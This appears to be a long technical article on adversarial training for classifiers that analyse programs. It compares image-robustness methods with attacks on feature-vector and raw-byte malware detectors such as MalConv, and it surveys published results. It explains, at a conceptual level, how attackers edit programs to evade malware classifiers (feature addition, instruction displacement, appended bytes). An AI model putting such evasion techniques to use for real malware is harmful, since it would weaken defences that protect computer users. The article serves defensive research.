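# Adversarial training for code and binary classifiers: does robustness carry over from images to program analysis?

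## Adversarial training for images, and what changes when the input is a program

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool by training it on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the classifier gets them wrong even though their true labels have not changed. Developers generate these examples against the model as it learns and train it on them with their correct labels. The method was developed mainly on images, where it is the most established empirical defence. Classifiers are also used on programs. Some antivirus products use them to separate malware from harmless software, and vulnerability detectors use them to find faulty code. An attacker who wants to evade one of these classifiers has to edit a program, and the rules for editing programs differ enough from those for images that success on images is weak evidence that the method will work on programs.

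Here is a small function in the language C, with a fault in it:

```c
int average(int total, int count) {
    return total / count;
}
```

The division fails when `count` is zero, so a working vulnerability detector should flag the function. Now rename `count` to `n`, and add a statement that creates a variable nothing else uses:

```c
int average(int total, int n) {
    int spare = 0;
    return total / n;
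}
```

The new version returns the same values as the old one and fails in the same cases. Both edits are semantics-preserving transformations, meaning they leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Whether the function is faulty depends on what it does, so the right answer is the same for both versions. If a classifier gives different answers, it is relying on something other than the fault.

Raff and Nicholas (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, report that most researchers took their harmless examples from an installation of Microsoft Windows. Models trained on such data learned to look for the string "Microsoft Windows" and to classify everything from other makers as malware. Such a model can score very well on test files from the same collection, but an attacker could presumably change its classification by adding a short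 piece of text.

### The min-max problem, and one training step

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

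Here x is an input from the data distribution D, y is its label, and δ is a change from a set S of allowed changes. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change that most increases the model's loss on x. The trainer solves the outer minimum by finding parameters that keep the loss low despite such changes.

For images, Mądry and colleagues let S contain every change that moves each colour value by no more than a fixed amount. This amount is the budget, the limit on how much an attack may change. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they set it to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a person will hardly notice. Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a neural network of this size, so they approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

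$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each colour value raises the loss. Although PGD stands for "projected gradient descent", it increases the loss here. It keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves each value by the step size α in that direction. It then applies the projection Π, which moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge.

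In one training step on a photograph of a ship, the trainer first shifts every colour value at random within the budget, then takes seven PGD steps of size 2. A value of 120 in the original can range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 117 and the gradient stays positive, the first five steps raise it to 127. The sixth would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128, where it remains after the seventh. The trainer then feeds the altered photograph to the network with the label "ship" and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. Because this changes the network slightly, the next examples have to be made against the new parameters. Data augmentation also trains on altered inputs, but the alterations are random rather than chosen to fool the model. Mądry and colleagues used it too, in the form of random crops and flips.

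Seven crude steps of PGD appear to be enough for training. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that PGD, restarted from 100,000 random points around a single image, kept ending at nearly the same loss, without outliers. A much worse alteration could still exist within the budget, but an attacker who relies on gradients seems unlikely to find it. The support for the outer step, which trains the network on the altered images, is also experimental. Danskin's theorem justifies training on the worst case when the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

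Robustness depended heavily on the strength of the training attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with a one-step attack that allowed large perturbations, it fitted the narrow range of examples that this attack produces and had no robustness to PGD. Network size also mattered. Very small networks trained with PGD gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training worked on them.

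### What the method achieves on images

The 2017 CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, which is its clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy, the share of attacked images it classified correctly, was 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with full knowledge of the model (a white-box attack). With 7 steps, it was 50.0%. Robust accuracy therefore depends on the attack used, and a stronger attack can only lower it. When the attack images were built against a separately trained copy of the network, without access to the original, the network classified 64.2% of them correctly.

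Robust accuracy has risen considerably since. The usual benchmark is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Its top CIFAR-10 network has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy at the same budget of 8, as Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench*. On ImageNet, a larger collection with a thousand classes, the best entry reaches 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy at a budget of 4. These results are not due to adversarial training alone. Both networks use the method introduced in *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes an adversarially trained network and inserts, before each activation function, an operator that blocks small variations of an internal feature around its mean. RobustBench's newest entry dates from 2024, so better networks may exist that nobody has submitted.

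Some attacked images have become hard for people as well, so it is unclear how much room is left above 75%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a small test in which human participants looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images that a network had got wrong. If they would have got the other 7,371 right, their average accuracy would be about 90% overall. Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from images whose original label is no longer correct after the attack.

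Robust networks lose more clean accuracy than most papers on them show, because those papers tend to compare new robust networks with old ones. Bunzel compared them with ordinary networks and found that the 98 CIFAR-10 entries at this budget were, on average, 12.0 percentage points below the best ordinary classifier. The average gap is 7.6 points against ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. This is probably the fairer comparison, though about half of the architecture matches across the whole benchmark are approximations. The leaderboard's top CIFAR-10 network is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier.

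Training also takes longer, requiring about ten times as much computation with ten attack steps per image, a common setting, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025). Some practitioners explicitly manage the drop in clean accuracy with a variant called TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered image to a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the altered and unaltered versions. The weight on the penalty controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

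All these figures are for attacks that can change every pixel slightly. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested networks against attacks that can change only 20 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels, but can set each to any value. Under the paper's strongest single attack, five RobustBench networks trained on small changes to all pixels had robust accuracy between 3.1% and 8.5%. Two networks trained on few-pixel changes had 34.8% and 58.0%.

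Even those two networks show that reusing the training attack as a test can be misleading. They had been trained against a version of PGD that changes only a few pixels, and when the same method attacked them again with a budget of 20 pixels, their accuracy was 75.0% and 80.5%. A random search with the same budget reduced it to 35.2% and 61.4%, although it is a black-box attack, which sees only the model's answers and should in theory be weaker. The random search did better because it doesn't use gradients, which in these networks misdirected the white-box PGD attack.

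Defended image models do even worse when tested against more kinds of change. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 of them against nine types of attack, including spatial distortions and colour shifts, each at 20 strengths. Average robustness had improved over time, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst-case attack. Poor carry-over between attacks is therefore not peculiar to code models, which can resist the edits they trained on and still fail against others.

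### What is different about a program

Other software usually turns a program into numbers, in one of many ways, before a classifier receives it. Raff and Nicholas divide the resulting features into static ones, which come from the file without running it, and dynamic ones, such as the sequence of calls to the operating system, which come from running it in a virtual machine. The choice of features determines which edits an attacker can use. Renaming the variable in `average` changes the input to a classifier that reads source text, but normally has no effect on one that reads the compiled file, since compilers discard such names unless someone asks for debugging information.

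The terms "problem space" and "feature space" come from *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019). The problem space contains the actual objects, in this case programs. The feature space contains the lists of numbers the classifier reads, and a feature mapping φ converts a program z to its features x = φ(z). With images the distinction hardly matters, because a picture is its pixel values, so computing the pixel values for an attack also produces the picture. Most research stayed in that setting. Pierazzi and colleagues counted over 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years, of which roughly 40 dealt with malware, and many of those worked only in feature space.

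Almost every part of the PGD step above fails for programs in some way, starting with the step size. There is no variable name 2/255 of the way from `count` to `n`, and an Android app either requests a permission or does not. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but even the smallest possible change to a program is a jump. Few-pixel attacks on images also make large changes to single values, so they give some idea of how poorly a gradient can predict the effect of such changes. On nine RobustBench networks, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the predicted effect of altering one more pixel with the true effect, and found correlations of only 0.10 to 0.28. On the two networks trained on few-pixel changes, the correlation was negative. The experiment did not involve code, but there is no obvious reason why a gradient should predict the effect of swapping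 a word any better.

For images, a budget of 8 per colour value preserves the label, because a ship that changes so little is still a ship. No natural distance between programs guarantees this. Renaming every variable in a long file can alter thousands of characters without changing how the program runs, while changing `<` to `<=` adds one character and may introduce a fault. For programs, the set S in the min-max formula therefore has to consist of semantics-preserving transformations. A numerical budget in features, bytes or queries instead measures the attacker's effort or how conspicuous the result is. No algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike, so one can usually only test, not prove, membership of S.

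Following the gradient can also produce an input that is not a working program. In a compiled file, changing a byte to the value that raises the loss most may make an instruction invalid. In a list of features, the change that raises the loss may be to delete an operating system call that the program needs. To prevent this, researchers often constrain attacks in feature space, for instance by letting them add features but never remove them. Such constraints help, but they only approximate the changes a programmer could make.

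Finally, φ cannot in general be inverted. Many different programs share the same features, and many feature vectors correspond to no program, so an attacker who finds a vector x + δ that fools the classifier has no general procedure for producing a program with those features. A change in feature space is realisable if some working program can produce it, and PGD does not identify which changes are realisable. For most software features φ is also not differentiable, so the attacker cannot propagate the gradient back through it to the program, whereas in an image network the gradient can be propagated back through the internal features. The attacker has to search instead, by trying edits to the program and keeping those that seem to help.

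### Four conditions for a realistic attack

Pierazzi and colleagues list four kinds of constraint that anyone designing an attack on real objects should state. The list is equally useful for judging a defence, because a classifier hardened against impossible attacks may be no better at resisting possible ones.

1. Available transformations: which edits the attacker can make automatically. An attacker may be able to add code to a finished program, for example, but not safely remove any.
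2. Preserved semantics: what has to stay the same. Since equivalence is undecidable in general, they define it through a suite of automated tests that the original and the edited program must both satisfy. This makes the condition as strong as the tests, and whether modified programs really still work is a matter for experiment.
3. Plausibility: the result has to look like a genuine member of its kind to a person who inspects it. A function full of variables named at random might pass every test and still catch a reviewer's eye.
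4. Robustness to preprocessing: the edit has to survive whatever ordinary processing comes before the classifier.

The statement `int spare = 0;` from the opening example does badly on the last of these. It preserves behaviour, anyone can insert it, and real code contains many similar unused variables. But a tool that strips unused code deletes it before the program reaches the classifier. An attack built from such statements may have a high attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs that are misclassified) in an experiment without that tool and a rate of zero in a system with it.

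Meeting all four conditions usually changes more than the attacker intended. Suppose the attacker wants one extra feature, a call to some library function. The call needs valid arguments, the arguments need code that creates them, and the library needs an import. Each of these may register as a feature in its own right. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features and write them as a vector η, so that an attack which aimed at x + δ arrives at

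$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x+\delta+\eta$$

where **T** is the sequence of edits. Side-effect features do not follow the gradient, so they may help the attack or spoil it. The same added code can produce different ones in different programs, and computing them in advance for every program is infeasible. Nothing in PGD on images corresponds to this. The projection Π also moves a point back into the allowed region, but there the region is a box and the correction takes one line of arithmetic.

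Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a realistic attack on a program can exist only if there is a successful attack in feature space under the matching constraints. (The converse requires an attacker who can set any feature to any value, which is possible with pixels but with few other inputs.) A classifier that withstands every allowed change to its feature vector would therefore withstand every program an attacker could build. A defender could then train entirely on feature vectors, much as with images, and never edit a program.

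The constraints must be loose enough to include the side-effect features, or real attacks will fall outside the region the training covered. But a region that loose will also contain a great many vectors that no program produces. Defending those vectors presumably uses model capacity and lowers clean accuracy, both of which were already scarce for images. Training on real edited programs avoids that waste, but each example takes far more work to make, and the training covers only the edits that somebody thought to implement. The theory does not establish whether it is worse to defend impossible vectors or to miss real attacks.

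### Four questions about robustness in program classifiers

Whether robustness carries over from images to program analysis is too broad to answer as a single question. At a minimum, adversarial training should stop the attack used in training, and on images it does so to a useful degree. For programs this needs checking, because the search for the worst edit may be so poor that the model never trains on a hard example. The results of 100,000 restarts of a search over program edits may not cluster the way they did for PGD.

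Another question is whether the training also stops attacks that use different edits, a better search over the same edits, or more knowledge of the model. The test has to include an attack that does not rely on the model's gradients. Without one, the test could repeat the mistake that made two image networks look 20 to 40 points better than they were. A certificate guarantees that no change within a stated size can alter the classifier's answer, so it would not depend on any particular attack, but adversarial training does not provide one.

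Adversarial training can also make a classifier less accurate on unmodified inputs. For malware detectors, clean accuracy is a poor measure of this harm because they scan far more harmless files than malicious ones. Raff and Nicholas cite a study of 100 million machines in which 94% of applications were unique to a single machine. A widely used detector must therefore classify hundreds of millions of files that it has not seen before, and an increase in false alarms too small to notice in an accuracy figure could make it unusable.

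The remaining question is whether the gain holds in use. CIFAR-10's test photographs have stayed the same for years, but the programs a detector must classify change over time. This temporal drift lowers the detector's accuracy. Compilers, libraries and the Windows programming interface all change, which affects both harmless and malicious software. Raff and Nicholas note that malware drifts faster because its developers keep rewriting it to escape detection. A detector can thus lose accuracy on new programs that nobody built as adversarial examples against it, and a test on attacked versions of old files will not measure that loss.

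## Malware detectors that read lists of features: the first use of the image method

Many malware detectors read a program as a vector of zeros and ones. Each entry stands for one property, such as calling a certain system function or requesting a certain permission, and is 1 if the program has it. Researchers applied adversarial training to these detectors early, presumably because the image method works on a fixed-length vector of numbers with almost no changes. They altered the vectors and mostly assumed, without checking, that a working program could produce the altered vector.

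### Retraining on a few adversarial examples

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, trained networks on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps of which 5,560 are malicious. They represented each app as a vector of 545,333 binary features, but the average malicious app has only 62 of them.

To attack the networks, Grosse and colleagues adapted the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and others had developed for images. The attacker computes how strongly each absent feature would push the network towards the answer "harmless", adds the feature with the largest effect, and then recomputes the effects, since each addition can change them. The attack stops when the network gives the wrong answer or after 20 additions. Grosse and colleagues allowed only additions that take one extra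 line in the app's manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. Against networks with two hidden layers of 200 units, the attack succeeded 63% to 69% of the time, with about 14 additions on average.

They then made adversarial examples against a trained network, mixed 20, 100 or 250 of them with harmless apps, and trained the network a little longer on the mixture. For a network whose training batches were 30% malware, 100 examples reduced the attack success rate from 73% to 67%, while 250 examples raised it to 79%. The 6-point reduction is doubtful because the paper's main results give a rate of 63%, not 73%, for an undefended network with the same architecture and malware share, a difference of 10 points.

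Distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities instead of the plain labels, did better. It lowered the attack success rate to 38.5% in the best case, but the second network missed more malware. Shortening the feature list mostly made networks easier to attack, and the attack succeeded 99% of the time against a network that read only manifest features.

Grosse and colleagues retrained the network only once, so they never trained it on adversarial examples made against its new parameters. They suggested repeating the process or building the attack into the loss function.

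### Putting the attacker inside the training

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, did build the attack into the loss. They kept the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues (also called a saddle-point problem), but the altered version x̄ of a malicious program x now has to come from this set:

$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{\bar{x}\in\{0,1\}^m : x\wedge\bar{x}=x\}$$

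The vector x ∧ x̄ has a 1 only where both x and x̄ have a 1. The condition x ∧ x̄ = x therefore means that the altered version keeps every feature of the original program, so the attacker may only add features. If a program has n of the m features, the set contains 2^(m−n) vectors, far too many to try one by one.

This set has no budget, because malware that calls extra functions is still malware, however many it calls.

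In each training batch, the trainer replaces the malicious programs with versions altered to evade the current network. Al-Dujaili and colleagues left the harmless programs unchanged because they reasoned that developers of such programs have no reason to want them flagged.

### One training step by hand

This example uses a linear detector with five features and invented weights. The detector adds up the weights of the features a program has, adds a constant, and flags the program as malware if the score s is above zero. For malware, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)), which grows as s falls.

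| Feature | Does the malware have it? | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connects to the internet | yes | 2.0 | 2.31 |
| Edits the registry | yes | 1.0 | 1.31 |
| Opens a window | no | −1.5 | −1.19 |
| Prints a document | no | −1.0 | −0.69 |
| Plays a sound | no | −0.3 | −0.30 |
| Constant | | −1.0 | −0.69 |

The malware scores 2.0 + 1.0 − 1.0 = 2.0, so the detector catches it. Suppose the attacker may add two features. Adding printing and a sound lowers the score to 0.7, a window and a sound to 0.2, and a window and printing to −0.5. The last pair is the worst case because the malware passes as harmless and the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.97. Removing the internet connection would lower the score by 2.0, more than any single addition, but the attacker can't do this under the add-only rule.

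The trainer takes one gradient step on the altered program with the label "malware". For this loss, the step raises the constant and the weight of every feature present by the learning rate times (1 − p), where p is the detector's estimated probability that the program is malware. A score of −0.5 gives p = 0.38, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the increase is 0.31. The altered program now scores 1.06. A window and printing are still the two additions that lower the score most, so no pair of additions now gets this malware past the detector.

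Ordinary training on the unaltered malware would have changed the detector much less. The detector already gave the correct answer a probability of 0.88, so the increase would have been only 0.06, and it would have applied only to the constant and the weights of the two features present. The attack would still have worked, with the altered malware scoring −0.32.

The adversarial update also causes a false alarm. A harmless program that connects to the internet and opens a window scored −0.5 before the update and scores 0.43 after it. Harmless programs in the same batch would push the weights back, but that conflicts with the push from the adversarial examples.

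### From gradient steps back to zeros and ones

In a linear detector, the worst additions are the absent features with the most negative weights. In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so the trainer has to search for the worst additions. Al-Dujaili and colleagues tried four search methods, each with 50 steps.

Two of them, dFGSM and rFGSM, treat the entries as if they could take any value between 0 and 1. They take PGD steps of size 0.02. An absent feature whose gradient stays positive for all 50 steps therefore travels the whole way from 0 to 1. Many others end up somewhere in between, so the values need rounding:

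- dFGSM uses a fixed threshold. Every entry above it becomes 1.
- rFGSM draws a separate random threshold for each entry, so that a value of 0.7 becomes 1 with a probability of 70%.

Both methods then restore any original features that were removed, and use the unaltered program instead if it has a higher loss than the rounded version.

Bit gradient ascent (BGA) and bit coordinate ascent (BCA) never use fractional feature values. At each step, BGA adds every absent feature whose gradient is at least the length of the whole gradient vector divided by √m, the size each of the m features' gradients would have if all were equal. BCA changes only the feature with the largest gradient at each step. Both methods return the visited vector with the highest loss.

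As the paper defines it, BCA appears to have a flaw. Its search for the best change includes removing features, but the add-only rule then reverses any removal. If a removal looks best, the vector stays the same and every later step selects that removal again.

### How the trained networks held up

Al-Dujaili and colleagues used 19,000 malicious and 19,000 harmless Windows programs, each described by which of 22,761 system functions it calls. They labelled the programs with VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines on a file. They counted a file as harmless if no engine flagged it and as malicious if more than half did, and left out the doubtful cases in between.

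They trained one network normally, one with each of the four methods, and one with JSMA examples. The table shows the percentage of malicious test files that each network classified as harmless, both unaltered and under each attack.

| Trained on | Unaltered | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered files | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| dFGSM | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
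| rFGSM | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| BGA | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| BCA | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| JSMA | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

Each hardened network withstood its own training attack almost perfectly. The dFGSM network, for instance, missed 6.4% of malware whether or not dFGSM had altered it. But the same network missed 99.2% of malware altered by JSMA, so a test with the training attack alone would have been badly misleading. Training with random rounding gave by far the best protection, but that network still missed 35.0% of malware altered by JSMA.

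The number of different examples used in training probably explains much of this. Al-Dujaili and colleagues estimated how many distinct malicious vectors each network was trained on. Training with random rounding produced four times as many as ordinary training, since the same program can come out differently each time. Training with BCA produced no more than ordinary training, to the precision they report, so the BCA network had hardly received any adversarial training, perhaps because the search so often got stuck. That would also explain why BCA fooled the ordinary network only 41.7% of the time, when every other attack reached 99.7%.

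Accuracy on unaltered files fell only slightly, from 91.9% for the ordinary network to 91.3% with random rounding. The share of malware missed fell from 8.1% to 5.7%, but the share of harmless files flagged rose from 8.2% to 11.8%. The linear example had the same side effect. The increase in false alarms is a considerable drawback for a detector that scans mostly harmless files, and the ordinary network's rate was already far too high for practical use.

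### Other image defences, and a test with unknown attacks

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019) compared twelve attacks and four defences from image research. Adversarial training was the only defence that helped much. It reduced the success rate of the JSMA attack from 100% to 27.5%, while distillation and an ensemble of three networks left it at 100%. The fourth defence, randomly switching off features, made the network miss 85.6% of unaltered malware.

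The adversarially trained network was trained on dFGSM examples, which only add features, and two attacks that only remove features still fooled it every time. The baseline figures in this comparison match those for a collection of just 398 apps, which would leave about 50 malicious ones for testing, so small differences mean little. But BGA had no effect on the undefended network and fooled the distilled one 100% of the time, a difference large enough to be informative. Other attacks that only add features had fooled the undefended network every time, so BGA must have missed adversarial examples that existed.

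In all these experiments the defender also chose the attacks. MIT Lincoln Laboratory chose them instead in the AICS 2019 challenge, which it organised for a workshop on AI and cyber security. Entrants received 12,536 labelled malware samples and had to sort another 3,133 into five types, such as worms and trojans. They did not know which test samples the organisers had altered, or how, and the 106,428 features had numbers instead of names. The score combined performance on altered and unaltered samples.

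*Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the winning entry, an ensemble of ten networks that scored 73.60%. The team could not tell which changes would keep the malware working, so they trained the networks on small changes of any kind.

In a follow-up, *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) reported that a similar ensemble of five classified 76.02% of the altered challenge samples correctly. On Android apps, where they ran the attacks themselves, their defence averaged 89.14% against white-box attacks and 98.49% against attacks built on a substitute network. They attributed the lower challenge result to not knowing the attacks used in it. That is probably part of the reason, but the challenge was also a harder task. Even without an attack,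 an undefended network reached an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false detections) of only about 85.5% across the five types.

Their Android tests also separate two kinds of attack. A network with adversarial training alone kept 90% to 97% robust accuracy against white-box gradient attacks that can change many features in one step. Against three that change one feature at a time, including JSMA and BCA, it kept only 61% to 70%. Al-Dujaili and colleagues' random-rounding network was likewise weakest against JSMA, and the image networks trained on small changes to all pixels did badly when an attacker changed only a few. Training on broad changes seems to leave a network exposed to a few well-chosen ones. (All of this assumes that the altered apps still work; in a small check by Li and colleagues, three of eight did not.)

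### How careless rounding flatters a defence

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) argue that earlier tests overestimated the robustness of such defences because those tests used attacks designed for continuous inputs and naively rounded the results.

In a made-up example of the problem, a detector gives a malicious program a score of 2.0, and adding any one of ten absent features would lower that score by 0.5. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a standard method for images, looks for the change with the smallest straight-line distance, so it raises all ten features from zero to just over 0.4. This brings the score just below zero, but rounding at a threshold of 0.5 then turns all ten features back into zeros. The resulting program is identical to the original, so the detector catches it and the experimenter records a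 success for the defence. Yet adding any five of the ten features would have lowered the score to -0.5 and fooled the detector.

Random rounding does somewhat better. Each feature has about a 40% chance of becoming 1, so at least five do in roughly 37% of attempts. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's own method, prioritised rounding, sorts the features by how far the attack moved them, switches them on one at a time, and checks the detector's output after each change. In the example, it produces a working attack after five additions and stops.

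Their experiments used 23,196 Android apps and 10,000 features. Against an undefended network, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 49.45% of the time with the better of the two older rounding methods and 100% of the time with prioritised rounding. Against a network trained with Al-Dujaili and colleagues' random-rounding method, prioritised rounding raised the attack's success rate from 26.10% to 68.36%. In each comparison, only the conversion to zeros and ones differed.

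Better rounding cannot rescue a search that heads for the wrong place, so they also designed an attack for binary features, called σ-binary. It minimises the detector's confidence that the program is malware plus a smooth count of the changed features:

$$\tilde{d}_H=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}$$

Here δᵢ is the change to feature i and σ is a small constant. Each term is zero for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for any sizeable change, so the sum approximates the number of changed features and still has a gradient the attack can follow. Spreading a change over ten features now gives a larger sum than concentrating it on five. The attack applies prioritised rounding throughout the search and keeps the successful version with the fewest changes.

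The next table gives its success rate at different budgets and the share of harmless apps that each network flags when there is no attack. MaxMA is adversarial training on a mixture of attacks. PAD-SMA combines such training with a second network that checks for signs of tampering.

| Network | Harmless apps flagged | Success with up to 10 changes | Up to 50 | No limit | Median changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
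| Undefended | 3.13% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| rFGSM training | 6.45% | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 10 |
| MaxMA | 9.61% | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 30 |
| PAD-SMA | 10.43% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 13 |

Four other defences used a tampering detector but no adversarial training. The attack beat each of them more than 90% of the time with ten changes, so they were about as weak as having no defence.

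PAD-SMA had looked much stronger in earlier tests, where 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on changes succeeded at most 16.55% of the time. Rounding explains only part of the difference, since the Carlini-Wagner attack with prioritised rounding still succeeded just 36.82% of the time. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also attribute the difference to short searches and settings not tuned to the defence under test. The attacker's knowledge matters even more. σ-binary succeeded against PAD-SMA only 3.32% of the time when it ignored the second network, and 94.56% when it accounted for it.

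The attack's 99.45% is not directly comparable with the 35.0% that JSMA achieved on Windows programs, because this rFGSM network is a new one trained on Android apps and the attack limits each feature's range instead of forbidding all removals. In both cases, though, an attack got past a network that had looked safe against the attack used to train it.

Adversarial training still made attacks harder. With MaxMA, the median number of changes rose from 4 to 30, and fewer than a quarter of attacks succeeded within ten changes. The benefit depends on whether anything limits the number of changes an attacker can make, since malware with fifty extra features can do the same damage as before. MaxMA also flagged three times as many harmless apps as the undefended network did.

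## Malware detectors that read raw bytes: training on altered executables

Some detectors read the raw bytes of a program file instead of a list of features. To train them on realistic adversarial examples, a defender has to edit actual executables throughout training. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) made this practical, at least for a well-equipped laboratory, and measured how much it helped against three kinds of edit.

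### How MalConv reads a file

The main test case for this training was MalConv, a neural network that Raff and others introduced in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017). It reads the first 2 MB of a file and pads shorter files. Each byte is a number from 0 to 255, used as a label rather than a quantity. In the machine code of most PCs, 116 starts an instruction to jump if two values were equal, and 117 starts one to jump if they weren't.

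MalConv replaces each byte value with eight learned numbers (an embedding), as *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) explains. Two sets of filters then scan the embedded file for patterns. The network multiplies the output of one set by the output of the other, which always lies between 0 and 1 and so determines how much of each pattern gets through. It keeps only each filter's strongest response across the whole file, and its last layers convert these responses into a probability that the file is malware. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) gives MalConv's size as 1,067,529 parameters, which is small by current standards.

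A network that keeps only its strongest response to a pattern loses the pattern's position in the file. A pattern typical of harmless software therefore presumably counts as much in bytes that never run as in the program's own code, which an attacker can exploit. The network may also learn shortcuts. Depending on the training data, it can end up associating malware with how a file's header is formed, according to *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019).

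Lucas and colleagues started from a MalConv network already trained on VTFeed, a collection of 278,316 Windows programs of up to 5 MB that first appeared in 2020. About half are counted as malicious because at least 40 antivirus engines flagged them, and no engine flagged the rest. The network classified 98.5% of the test files correctly. With the threshold set to allow 0.1% false positives, or about 14 of the 13,926 harmless test files, it detected 96.1% of the malicious ones.

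### Three ways to alter a working program

The attacks differ in which bytes they can change:

- In-place replacement (IPR) rewrites instructions without making the file longer. Adding 24 to a number can become subtracting −24, and two instructions that don't depend on each other can trade places.
- Displacement (Disp) moves a block of instructions to another part of the file, connects it with jumps, and fills the gap with instructions that have no effect. Many instructions have no effect, so the attacker can choose among many different byte values for the gap.
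- The Kreuk attack, named after the lead author of the paper that introduced it, adds bytes at the end of the file. The program never executes them, so they can have any value.

Disp and Kreuk can enlarge the file by up to 1%, 3% or 5%, depending on the budget. IPR has no budget, but it can only change bytes for which an equivalent rewrite exists.

Kreuk, IPR and Disp are all white-box attacks guided by the gradient, which exists for the embedding but not for the bytes. Kreuk moves the embedding of an added byte in the direction that raises the loss, then picks the byte value whose eight-number embedding is closest to the result. It repeats this many times because changing one byte alters the gradient for the others. IPR and Disp generate a possible edit, check which way it would move the embedding, and keep it if that direction roughly agrees with the gradient. For example, with an embedding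 of two numbers instead of eight, suppose the gradient is (1, −2) and an edit would move the embedding by (0.5, 0.1). The dot product is 1 × 0.5 + (−2) × 0.1 = 0.3, which is positive, so the attacker keeps the edit.

Against the original network, Disp succeeded 90% of the time on average over the three budgets, Kreuk 84% and IPR 26%. An attack succeeded if the file's score fell below the detection threshold. The attacker could make up to 200 passes over each file, trying further edits each time.

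### From 31 years to a few days

Each training batch had eight files, four of them adversarial examples, so one pass through the training data (55,000 batches) required 220,000 adversarial examples. In earlier work, an IPR attack took 4,424 seconds on average. At that rate, making the examples one after another would have taken about 31 years.

Lucas and colleagues reduced this in three ways:

- They limited the attacks used in training to between one and ten passes over a file. Most successful Disp attacks had needed only one pass anyway, and about a third of successful IPR attacks needed no more than five.
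- They removed unnecessary computation and fixed some rare cases that had taken days. With five passes, the average IPR attack went from 2,116 seconds to 132 and the average Disp attack from 233 to 63.
- They spread the work over more than 140 parallel workers on thirteen servers. Each worker fetched the current network, altered one file to fool it and sent the result to a central training process.

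One pass through the data then took between one and ten days. The adversarial examples were slightly out of date by the time they were used, which doesn't happen with images. With 140 attacks running at once and four results used per batch, the network would have been updated roughly 35 times between the start of an attack and the use of its result. The delay seems to have done little harm.

Limiting the number of passes in training also reduced robustness less than one might expect. Training with a single pass of Disp, which took 28 seconds per example, reduced the success rate of the full 200-pass attack from 90% to 30%. The rate fell to 16% with three passes, 13% with five, and 9% with ten, which took 101 seconds per example. The budget used in training made even less difference. Averaged over all three budgets, Disp attacks succeeded 20% of the time against networks trained only on Disp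 attacks with a 1% budget, and 16% of the time against networks trained on all three. On images, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that training with a weak attack could give no protection against a stronger one.

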